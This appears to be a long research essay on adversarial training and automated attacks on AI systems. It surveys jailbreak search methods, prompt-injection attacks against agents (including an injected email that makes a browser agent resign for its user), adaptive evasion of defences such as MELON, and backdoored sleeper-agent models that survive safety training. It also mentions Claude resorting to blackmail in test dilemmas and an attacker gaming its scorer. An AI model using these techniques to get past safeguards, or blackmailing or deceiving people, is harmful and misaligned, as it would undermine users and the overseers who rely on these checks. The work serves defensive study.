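How long an attacker takes per success depends heavily on what counts as one. In Redwood's experiment, a contractor succeeded if the classifier accepted a snippet and other people agreed that it described an injury, however slight or indirect. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that contractors tended to produce ambiguous cases, especially against the more robust classifiers. In one rewrite, a character says "Say hello to my brother", and the reader must infer from a mention of an inferno that the brother is dead. In another, a man's trouser leg slowly darkens.

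These cases were unclear enough that two people labelling the same adversarial snippet disagreed 10.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for ordinary snippets. The researchers had tried to correct the drift by showing contractors how labellers had judged their work. The share of rewrites that labellers called injurious rose from 40 to 70 per cent during data collection, but many of those were still borderline.

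To see whether the remaining failures were less serious, one researcher rated ten attacks against each classifier from 1 to 10 for severity and clarity, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. Attacks on the later versions seemed somewhat milder. The worst one against the baseline was a joke about a character who had just lost his only hand, while the worst against the final classifier implied that someone's father had died earlier. This evidence is weak because it comes from one person's judgement of 40 snippets. The researchers also found more egregious failures when they themselves attacked the classifiers, partly because they used different tactics from the contractors.

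The failures in the random test were mostly borderline too. Between them, the four classifiers missed four different injuries, only one of which the researchers considered clearly an injury. The first three classifiers missed it and the final one caught it, which is what adversarial training should achieve, but one example is weak evidence.

Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, blamed the instructions for the borderline attacks. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do this is to make the injury harder to see. He thought that rewarding contractors for the most egregious failure they could find would have given the project a better chance of eliminating the worst failures.

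The timings are therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to find a serious failure. Many of the successes that took 26 minutes would not have counted if the overseer had accepted only clear-cut injuries. Redwood had not measured how long it would take to find examples with clear-cut injuries, or how much the tool would help. Ziegler guessed that it would help much more than it did with the weak examples, because disguising a clear-cut injury requires replacing many words one after another, which is very laborious by hand.

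### The retraction and the diagnosis

After the paper came out, a Redwood researcher used the tool to build a clear-cut failure in about 40 minutes. In it, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and then the sentence trails off into irrelevant words about patrol vehicles and spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury, below even the strict threshold. This does not refute Ziegler's estimate of several hours, which was for a person without tools. But it does show that the system fell short of the project's goal, which was to never produce injuries as far as anyone could tell.

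In the same post, dmz disavowed the tone of Redwood's original announcement, writing, "We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished." Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated highly egregious failures. He did not think the project was a proper negative result either, since the team's own choices might explain why it fell short.

Besides the contractors' incentives, he pointed to the small number of training rounds. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors who found a trick that worked could keep using it for weeks, and many did. With frequent retraining on small batches, the classifier might have learned to resist each trick soon after it appeared, forcing contractors to look for new ones. He also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning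 to recognise the style of these particular attacks.

The classifier's small size was another problem. The team tested it on tool-assisted rewrites held out from training, using an ordinary cut-off of 50 per cent instead of the strict threshold of 0.2 per cent. It classified more than 99 per cent of them as harmless, although labellers had found most such rewrites injurious. The classifier had not learned to recognise these injuries. Adversarial training had presumably raised the rewrites' scores just enough for many to cross the strict threshold.

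A larger model would probably have done better, but Ziegler did not think this would have taught the team much about alignment, because the task was partly at fault. Even an aligned model would make benign failures at it, simply by not understanding a sentence. An early version of the classifier accepted a passage in which priests aim deadly spells at a character and the next sentence reports that "they were successful". The classifier had probably missed what the priests had succeeded in doing. Smaller language models continued the story as though nothing bad had happened, while the largest version of GPT-3 understood it.

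Redwood anticipated this problem and initially planned not to count injuries that the generator did not understand either. Judging what a model understands proved difficult, and the distinction never became clear. The final tests counted every injury that a human labeller recognised.

Ziegler proposed a task in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe. The team could define injury to cover only vivid descriptions and train the generator itself to avoid them, without relying on a filter. A model too weak to describe an injury vividly would then almost never fail, and a failure would show that the model understood injuries well enough to learn to avoid them. He told Filan that he also regretted the lack of a safety margin, because Redwood had used the same broad definition of injury for training and testing. He would have preferred to test against a narrow definition and train against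 a wider one, so that a mistake near the edge of the wider one would be harmless.

No experiment tested these explanations by changing one thing and measuring the effect. The finding about the small classifier is the best documented, because the team could see directly that the model had not fitted the data. The argument about incentives is also plausible, because the contractors did what their instructions rewarded. Redwood did not rerun the project with better instructions, more rounds and a larger model, which would have meant starting almost from scratch. The team moved instead to simpler tasks in which a program could check for failures. dmz concluded that a team that makes many mistakes will not easily achieve robustness in a difficult setting, and that the results are little evidence of what better execution could achieve.

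### Help from AI

Redwood's tool was already a simple form of AI assistance, since a language model suggested the replacement words. Ziegler and colleagues mention two precedents. Wallace and colleagues highlighted influential words for human attackers, and Bartolo and colleagues had a language model propose trick questions for people to use. The Redwood team never measured the effects of its highlighting and its word menu separately, so it is unclear which saved the contractors' time. As an improvement, the team considered having the software fill in longer phrases.

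AI can help an attacker think of a new approach, adjust the wording until the model fails, and check that the result is a real failure. Redwood's word menu helped with the wording. Paraphrasing produced many more snippets, but only about a fifth were injurious and none introduced a new approach. The contractors came up with the new approaches, but they had only a few. The measured gain of 1.5 to 1.7 from single-word suggestions is therefore a poor guide to what people could do with an assistant that drafts a whole scene, sees the score and tries something different.

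People also had to check the attempts, and a small test suggests that a model could do some of this work. Quintin Pope, a commenter on the post by dmz, gave GPT-3 the snippet about the exploding eyes and asked whether it contained violence or injury. GPT-3 got it wrong when it answered directly and right when Pope had it go through the text step by step. A reply pointed out that this was unsurprising, because the researcher had designed the snippet to fool a different model, and that the important question is how easily someone with the tool can find a failure in whichever model they are attacking. Pope's result may still be useful to attackers, because a stronger model that recognises injuries the classifier misses could discard failed attempts before a person has to read them. Attackers would not have this help against a system that is already the best available judge.

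Redwood's researchers wrote that an approach relying on the ingenuity of human attackers would not ensure good behaviour from superhuman models. But they thought that learning to do the manual version well was probably necessary before anyone could study the more complicated methods that might ensure it.

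## How far does automated attack search get?

Redwood's contractors needed 26 minutes for each successful attack on the final classifier, so a program that could write attacks by itself would have saved a lot of work. The team considered training a language model to do this but decided against it, for a reason given in the project announcement. If the attacker and the classifier start from the same base model, a network that has learned general language skills but no particular task, they contain roughly the same knowledge. If the attacker can learn to write a certain set of injuries reliably, the classifier should be able to learn to recognize them as injuries, given equivalent training data, and none of them would fool it.

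Redwood's classifier did not share a base model with its other models, but the team expected developers of very powerful systems to build the attacker and the target from the same base model. The team thought the argument might be worth testing in practice.

### What the argument leaves out

The argument is about what the target could learn, but an attack's success depends on what the target has learned so far. The attacker is trained against one fixed version of the target, with feedback on which attempts succeed. The target learns nothing from those attempts until its developers collect them and use them to retrain it. The argument may hold after many rounds of retraining, but until then the attacker has been trained on information about the target's mistakes that the target has not been trained on.

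*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attacker that researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI trained against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacker used less than 14 per cent of the computation that had gone into training KataGo, yet it won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since they are built to resist an opponent and KataGo also looks ahead through possible moves before it plays. The attacker won by learning where KataGo goes wrong, since with so much less training it can hardly have known more about Go in general.

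Two parties with equal knowledge can also face tasks of unequal difficulty. Anyone who knows arithmetic can multiply two large prime numbers, but someone else with the same knowledge may be unable to recover the primes from the product. Likewise, an attacker may be able to construct an input that a model of equal ability misreads. The attacker can also discard its failed attempts, while the target has to get every input right.

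An attacker with no more knowledge than its target can therefore still have several advantages: access to gradients, more computation for each attempt, many attempts with a checker to sort them, and a target that stays the same while the attacker adapts. All of these depend on a way to recognise success. In Go, the rules determine who has won. Redwood had no such checker for injuries, which is one reason its experience with human attackers is weak evidence of what programs can do on tasks where a computer can check the result.

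### The main kinds of search

Most automated attacks follow the same loop, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides into four steps. The program proposes inputs, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising inputs and uses them to guide its next proposals. Methods differ mainly in where the proposals come from and how much of the target the attacker must see.

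Gradient-guided search needs full access to the model. Against image classifiers, it takes little compute and finds failures far more reliably than a person could. Text is harder to search because it consists of separate tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a gradient may point to a spot between two tokens where no text exists. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a string of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

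Another approach uses a second language model to write the test prompts. This model reads the target's answers, often with a score from a judge, and revises its prompts much as a human attacker would. It needs only an ordinary customer's access to the target and is typically limited to tens or hundreds of queries. Reinforcement learning goes further by training the attacking model itself, rewarding each success so that the rewarded tactics become more likely. This method can also work from the target's answers alone, but the developers must pay for the training and supply a reward that tracks real success.

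The crudest method is repeated sampling, in which a program makes random changes to a request and sends each version to the target until one works. This requires many queries and a checker for the answers, but no gradients, scores or understanding of the target.

### Many attempts and a checker

Repeated sampling is the most direct test of what an attacker can achieve through the number of attempts alone, since the attacker has no knowledge to use. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly altered the spelling and capitalisation of 159 harmful requests, up to 10,000 times each. At least one version succeeded for 89 per cent of the requests to GPT-4o and 78 per cent of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to only 0.6 per cent of the unaltered requests when each was sent once.

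Many of the successes came within the first hundred attempts, which were enough to succeed on 41 per cent of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, at a cost of $9, on half of those to GPT-4o. Inputs that had worked once produced harm only about 20 per cent of the time when the team sent them again. The attack worked by making many attempts, each with a modest chance of success.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the number of attempts, N, roughly according to a power law,

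$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This let them forecast the result of 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, typically to within about five percentage points.

Later research has looked for the reason behind this pattern. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) starts from the idea that some requests are much harder to get through than others. Let θ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a particular request. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. But the average over many requests falls more slowly, because the easy ones soon drop out and leave the hard ones behind. If θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters α and β, then for large N

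$$\text{share of requests still unbroken} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The fraction in front is a constant, so the speed at which the remaining share shrinks depends on α, which is small when many requests have a θ close to zero. With an α of 0.3, for instance, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to halve the remaining share. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in software testing.

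Researchers dispute the exact form of the law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) presents evidence that success does not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that growth becomes exponential after very many attempts, and the paper attributes this change to the small number of requests in the test sets. That explanation makes sense mathematically, because any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, its chance of surviving every attempt falls exponentially as attempts increase.

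A large N can also be misleading. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts count separately only if they differ, which requires randomness in the prompt, the target or its defences. Sending the same prompt a thousand times to a system that always gives the same answer counts as one attempt.

For a high-stakes system, the main limit is the size of θ. If one attempt in a billion succeeds, an attacker with 10,000 attempts has a one in 100,000 chance of any success. Random variation alone will not find failures that rare, so the attacker needs a better starting point. When Hughes and colleagues combined random variation with another known attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they needed 274 attempts instead of 6,000 to reach 74 per cent success.

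The checker has to be very accurate too. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 attempts at a request will produce about ten false alarms. Hughes's team had people review every answer that its automatic judge flagged.

### Adapting to a fixed defence

The strongest evidence for automated search in 2025 came from attacks on 12 published defences by Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or web page. The designers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but they had usually tested them with fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose search programs that took no account of the defence.

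The prompt injection tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, calendars and similar tasks. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task, which a program can check. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidate texts at a time, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the search program kept a varied collection of the best attempts to build on. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

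| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks which parts of the input to trust, Protect AI and PIGuard are filters that look for injected instructions, and MELON compares two runs of the agent. Judged by the fixed attack alone, GPT-5 Mini would look completely secure, with or without a defence. Successful searches against the undefended models also took few queries, with a median of 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent.

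Tests of the MELON defence directly measured how much an attacker gains from knowing how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. When the agent used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios if the attacking model had no information about MELON. After the researchers told the attacking model how MELON worked, it soon learned to write instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

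Defences that rely on training did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had an attack success rate of 2 per cent in its original tests and 96 per cent against the search. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, using five attempts in each of 32 sessions per request. Data Sentinel's designers had trained it specifically to withstand adaptive attacks. Another attacker trained by reinforcement learning did badly against it at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and rapidly refined them.

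Nasr and colleagues conclude from these failures, as from earlier work on images, that training on a fixed collection of attacks gives little protection against an attacker that adapts. By their account, adversarial training has a record of real improvement only when it generates new attacks against the current model throughout training, and even then it protects only against the kinds of attack that the search can produce. Redwood had come to suspect something similar about its own project.

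People still did better than the search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, which shared 29 scenarios with the automated tests. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, but the search beat the other two.

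More queries alone would probably not have closed the gap, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Several separate runs might have helped more, since results varied widely between runs. The researchers noticed no entirely new strategy among the attacks. The search was good at selecting and adjusting known tricks, which is enough to break a defence but may leave other kinds of failure undiscovered.

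One attacker learned to exploit the automatic scoring by repeating a phrase many times until the target echoed it. This raised the attacker's score but was not evidence about the defence, so the team checked all the attacks by hand. Developers who train on such attacks without checking them risk teaching the target to resist attacks that only work because of a flaw in the scoring.

### Attackers of equal ability

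If Redwood's argument is right, an attacker will struggle against a target as capable as itself. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this by running more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They first retrained 22 open models to stop refusing to take part in attacks. Each model then used up to four methods of writing jailbreak prompts, with as many as 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

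Better models were better attackers, and better models were also harder to attack. For most targets, success depended on the difference between the two scores. To put this difference on an unlimited scale, the researchers used the function logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half. If the attacker scores A on the test and the target scores T, the typical relationship across targets is

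$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = 1.73\,\bigl[\operatorname{logit}(A)-\operatorname{logit}(T)\bigr]-0.79.$$

When the attacker and target score the same, the bracket is zero and the formula gives the attacker success on about 31 per cent of requests. Against a target that scores 50 per cent on the test, it gives 48 per cent success for an attacker that scores 60 per cent, and 9 per cent for one that scores 30 per cent.

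This counts against the strong form of Redwood's argument but supports part of it. An attacker as capable as its target is far from useless, but attackers quickly become ineffective as they get weaker than the target. This is a problem for developers, because a weak attacker may find nothing only because it is weak. The release of a stronger open model can also make a deployed model easier to attack, even if the deployed model hasn't changed, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems after each such release.

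Another experiment tested how much the judge contributed by pairing the same attacker with judges of different quality. With a better judge, the attempt that the attacker ranked highest was more likely to succeed. But when a separate, neutral judge examined all 25 attempts afterwards, the success rate hardly varied with the judge used during the search. A better judge helped the attacker pick out its best prompt but did little to help it write better ones. An attacker that can have every attempt checked at the end therefore gains little from a better judge during the search.

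The same formula predicts that human attackers' success rate would fall to about 11 per cent against a model that scores 95 per cent on MMLU-Pro, on the researchers' assumption that an expert scores 89.8. This extrapolation is shaky because a test of academic knowledge does not measure inventiveness, and because people reuse a trick that works on one request when they try the next, which the four automated methods did not do. The formula may also underestimate models trained specifically to attack. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores would suggest, probably because of their safety training, so capability is not the only thing that protects a target.

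Even an 11 per cent attack success rate would be far too high in a high-stakes setting. The budget of 25 attempts was also small compared with the 800 queries used in the attacks on published defences. In those attacks, an attacker built on Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Gemini 2.5 Pro itself in every undefended scenario. The task was different from obtaining harmful information, but using the same model as attacker and target did not hamper the attack.

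### Computation on both sides

Developers can respond to stronger attacks with more adversarial training, so it matters whether attackers or developers gain more from the same spending. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured this on text classifiers, because a program can check whether an attack on one has succeeded and because even very small models can classify text. The models in one family, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

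Greater size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film-review classification, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another despite being more than 50 times larger. These classifiers had received no safety training, which may explain why the pattern is less regular than the one Panfilov's team found in chat models.

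The researchers then trained the classifiers against the attack. In each round they ran GCG on the current version, added 200 attacks to a pool whether or not they had succeeded, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20, and further rounds brought it below 5. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total.

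Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep its success rate at 2 per cent as the defender uses more for training. The attacker's requirement grows roughly as Dˢ, where D is the defender's computation. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double its computation whenever the defender did. For every model size in the study, s was below 1, so the attacker needed less than a doubling. With an s of 0.8, for example, it would need only 74 per cent more.

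But for the same amount of defensive compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continues well beyond the models in the experiment, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. However, the trend was measured at a 2 per cent attack success rate, far above the failure rates that a high-stakes system would require, and the same exponent may not apply at those lower rates.

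The figures apply most directly when the attacker uses the method the defender trained against. Training against GCG also helped against a weaker method, but it gave no reliable protection when the attacker moved the attack text from the end of the prompt to the beginning. The defender did even worse when the attack was new.

### How laboratories train against automated attackers

AI companies now run automated attackers while developing their agents, mostly to reduce prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains Google DeepMind's approach. People had found the first successful attacks on Gemini by hand, but they could not keep up with new versions, and because the model's answers varied randomly, they had to try every attack many times.

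In Google's tests, the attacker tries to steal private information, such as a passport number, from a user's conversation with Gemini. For each scenario, the team generated 2,000 artificial conversations and kept some out of the attack search. An attack has to work on these held-out conversations, because a real attacker would not know what the user had said. This is harder than finding one input that works once.

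Google built four attackers. Two use the probability that Gemini will carry out the theft, which Google can see and most outsiders cannot. One of these uses one model to suggest attacks and another to criticise them, while the other adds random tokens and keeps those that raise the probability. In early trials, the random-token method was more efficient than GCG at finding attacks that worked across conversations, though it used no gradients. The remaining two attackers use only Gemini's responses. One revises its attacks in a branching search, and the other rewrites successful attacks for new situations. The rewriting method can produce many thousands of varied examples in the time the others take to find a handful, and Google used it as the main source of attacks for training Gemini 2.5.

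In an example from Google, Gemini 2.0 sends a passport number to the attacker, while Gemini 2.5 detects the attempt and warns the user. Yet Nasr and colleagues broke Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to the generation that received this training, in all 80 scenarios when they added no other defence. A search with a few hundred queries could therefore still find failures easily. Their result does not show that the training was useless, because they used different scenarios and did not test an untrained version for comparison. They also attacked the model without the additional safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products.

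OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more powerful attacker, used against an agent that operates a web browser for a user. OpenAI trained some of its most capable language models by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator, which returns all of the browser agent's actions and its private reasoning. The attacker then revises the attack and tries again, several times if necessary. Outsiders can't see this reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

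In one test, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to write a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Some successful attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI also saw strategies that were absent from its human red-teaming campaign and from outside reports, whereas Nasr's team had seen nothing fundamentally new from its search. Both observations are informal, but OpenAI's attacker had far more training and could see much more of its target.

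This is close to the experiment that Redwood decided against, with a trained attacker and a target of broadly similar ability. The attacker succeeded, and OpenAI used the attacks to train an updated agent, which it released to all Atlas users. OpenAI repeats this process as the attacker finds new attacks. Each round adds more of the equivalent training data that Redwood assumes in its argument, so later rounds would test the argument better. That test requires success rates before and after retraining, which the post does not include.

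OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and hopes to make attacks steadily harder. It also watches for attacks in real use and trains on what it learns. That is sensible for a browser agent whose mistakes people can often repair. But it lets users encounter some failures before the automated attacker finds them, which Christiano's rules for a high-stakes system do not allow.

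## Must the adversary find every failure, or one of each kind?

OpenAI retrains its browser agent when its automated attacker finds new attacks, and the value of each round depends on how well the agent generalizes from them. If the agent learned to resist only the exact inputs in its training data, the adversary would have to find every failing input before deployment, which is impossible. If a few examples taught the agent to avoid a whole kind of failure, the adversary would need to find only a few of each kind. Training might even remove kinds of failure the adversary never found, if they shared a cause with kinds it did find.

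### A hundred kinds of failure

Suppose that a system has 100 kinds of failure, and that each kind occurs once in ten million uses. In a billion uses, each kind causes 100 failures, for a total of 10,000. An adversary finds 95 of the kinds, and training removes those completely but does nothing to the other five. Those five still cause 500 failures, so the total has fallen only 20-fold. Finding 99 kinds would still leave 100 failures.

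Complete removal is an optimistic assumption. Let r be the share of a kind that training removes once the adversary has found some of its members, and let g be the share that the same training removes from each kind the adversary missed. The expected number of failures in a billion uses is then

$$100\,[\,95(1-r)+5(1-g)\,].$$

| Removed from the 95 kinds found (r) | Removed from the 5 kinds missed (g) | Failures in a billion uses |
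|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 500 |
| 99% | 0% | 595 |
| 90% | 0% | 1,450 |
| 50% | 0% | 5,250 |
| 99% | 90% | 145 |
| 100% | 90% | 50 |

When r is 90 per cent, 950 failures remain from the 95 known kinds, nearly twice as many as the five unknown kinds cause. Developers would then gain more from better training than from finding the last five kinds.

To keep the risk of any catastrophe to 1 per cent, the expected number of failures has to be about 0.01. Even if training completely removed the 95 known kinds, it would also have to remove 99.998 per cent of the failures in the five kinds that nobody had found. If the adversary finds all 100 kinds, g no longer matters, but r must reach 99.9999 per cent.

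Several rounds of training could in principle reduce a kind of failure to a millionth of its original frequency. This takes six rounds if each removes 90 per cent of what is left, or 20 if each removes half. But the adversary must supply fresh examples for every round. At 90 per cent, the failures left by the start of the sixth round are 100,000 times rarer than at the outset, and five rounds of training on other failures of the same kind have not fixed them.

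### Learning to recognise the attack

Training can make attacks less successful without teaching the model what it was supposed to learn. Adversarial examples often differ from ordinary inputs in ways unrelated to the failure. For instance, the snippets from Redwood's rewriting tool contained words chosen because they lowered the classifier's score, and such words can look out of place in a story. A classifier that learned to flag odd wording would catch more of these snippets without getting better at recognizing injuries, and would still miss an injury described in ordinary prose.

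Redwood suspected that this explained much of its measured gain, and the results fit that suspicion, since adversarial training slowed the contractors down but did not measurably change the failure rate on ordinary text. A similar shortcut may explain why Howe and colleagues' classifiers no longer reliably resisted an attack once it moved to the start of the prompt.

As a remedy, Redwood proposed retraining the classifier after every small batch of attacks. Attackers would then have to avoid each telltale sign of an attack once the classifier had learned it. After enough rounds, successful attacks should look just like ordinary inputs. The classifier can then improve only by learning what an injury is, and that improvement should carry over to ordinary use.

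This works only while the attackers keep succeeding. If they run out of ideas while some signs remain, the classifier has learned to resist those attackers and perhaps little else. Redwood expected developers to face this problem all the way up to very powerful systems. Researchers at FAR.AI later tried similar many-round training on Go programs.

### Hardened Go programs

The attacker that beat the Go program KataGo relied on a trick called the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo doesn't notice that it is in danger. Amateur players can easily learn to defend against the trick.

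Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove this weakness. KataGo's developer had already started some of the program's practice games from cyclic positions. The resulting version never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained that attacker further against the new version, it won 92 per cent of games. The extra training took 8 per cent as much computation as the defence, and the attacker needed only a slight variation on its old strategy.

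The team then ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. Each defender soon beat the attacker from the previous round in more than 95 per cent of games, but the ninth attacker still won up to 90 per cent of its games against the ninth defender. When the defender ran 65,536 steps of look-ahead before each move, the attacker won 42 per cent. KataGo already plays better than any human with 64 steps.

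A separate attacker, which had never played against the earlier defenders, also learned to beat the final defender. It used less than 5 per cent of the defender's training computation and won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps of look-ahead. At 4,096 steps it won only 4 per cent, whereas the original attacker had won 97 per cent at that setting against a KataGo without the extra training. The nine rounds therefore protected the defender against some attackers, but not all.

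Most of the reliable new attacks were also cyclic, but the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it varied. A person who can defend against one of these variants has little more trouble with the others, whereas each seems to have been partly a new problem for the program. So developers can't tell how many kinds of failure a model has by grouping the failures that seem alike to them. One such group may include dozens of kinds for the model, and the adversary may have to find examples of each.

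A program with a different type of neural network from KataGo's still lost 78 per cent of its games to an adapted cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and so never meets an opponent that plays differently.

They did find that defending against any fixed attack took much less computation than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, their attackers used 18 times as much computation as their defenders. A faster way to generate varied attacks might therefore produce a much stronger Go program. The programs in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the result doesn't show whether training against hundreds of varied attackers would work when training against nine did not.

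### Planted triggers

In the Go experiments, the researchers could discover a surviving weakness only by training another attacker to find it. Researchers who plant a weakness can check for it directly. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the input. After putting the models through safety training, they could use the trigger to see whether the models still misbehaved.

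*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that bad behaviour tied to a trigger could persist through several standard methods, including adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which made the behaviour harder to detect. This is a more dangerous form of the telltale-signs problem. When training corrects bad behaviour on inputs without the trigger, a model can comply with every correction and still misbehave when the trigger is present. A developer who did not know the trigger would see the failures disappear and conclude that the training had worked.

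Later research found that a different kind of adversary could do better. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments on five other models with planted keyword triggers. The researchers did not use the triggers in training, but altered the models' activations to bring out harmful answers and trained the models to prefer harmless answers despite the alterations. This was very successful at removing the planted behaviour in all five models. The researchers needed to know roughly what the harmful answers would look like, and the experiment was not a direct retest of *Sleeper Agents* because the models were different. But it shows that training can remove a planted behaviour even when the adversary never finds the input that sets it off.

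### Fixes tested on other failures

Developers of language models have since measured how well their fixes carry over to situations outside the training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes tests that place Claude in ethical dilemmas where it might resort to blackmail. Training on very similar dilemmas greatly reduced the blackmail rate but did not improve Claude's results on a separate alignment assessment that the training was not modeled on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero this way but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

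Anthropic considers this sort of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A developer who trains on a test's own scenarios can no longer rely on that test to warn of misalignment. In the example of 100 kinds, the 95 known kinds would disappear from the test results, and the other five would stay as common as before.

Training generalised better when the material looked nothing like the tests. Anthropic trained Claude on documents about the principles it was meant to follow and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Together these could reduce the misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. Anthropic also found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain its choices helped.

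*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) supports the point about reasons with a small experiment, which trained a four-billion-parameter model to consider animal suffering when giving advice. Models trained on examples that included reasoning showed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on the same sort of examples with the reasoning removed. They also answered coding and science questions normally where animal welfare was irrelevant, so they had not just learned to always mention animals.

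The broadest recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already used an agent to reduce a few such failures. Chen and colleagues ran a larger search and tested more rigorously whether the fixes carried over.

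The agents worked in teams of five, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The models were small, with two to seven billion parameters. Each team tried to improve its model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once, without seeing the test questions. Chen and colleagues then tested the model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score during the search also beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The selected methods still helped models up to 4.7 times larger.

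The number of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When one team worked against a single prompt injection test, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The same method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on a second prompt injection test and widened it by 11.9 per cent on a third. Three other teams each worked against a single jailbreak benchmark and made progress on it, but almost none of that progress carried over to the other benchmarks.

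Finding one form of a failure is therefore not enough, even when the developers regard all its forms as the same problem. The agents needed several varied examples of the failure before their fixes generalized. An adversary probably has to supply several varied examples too, though the agents were improving benchmark scores and did not search for new failing inputs.

The most successful method against deception trained the model to correct a false statement in a passage, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, before continuing the passage. A model could pass this exercise by contradicting every passage, so the agents added matching passages with the true statement, which the model had to accept. The two passages differed only in whether the statement was true, so the model could not rely on any other cue. A developer could do the same with attacks by pairing each one with a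 harmless input that has the same odd wording or format.

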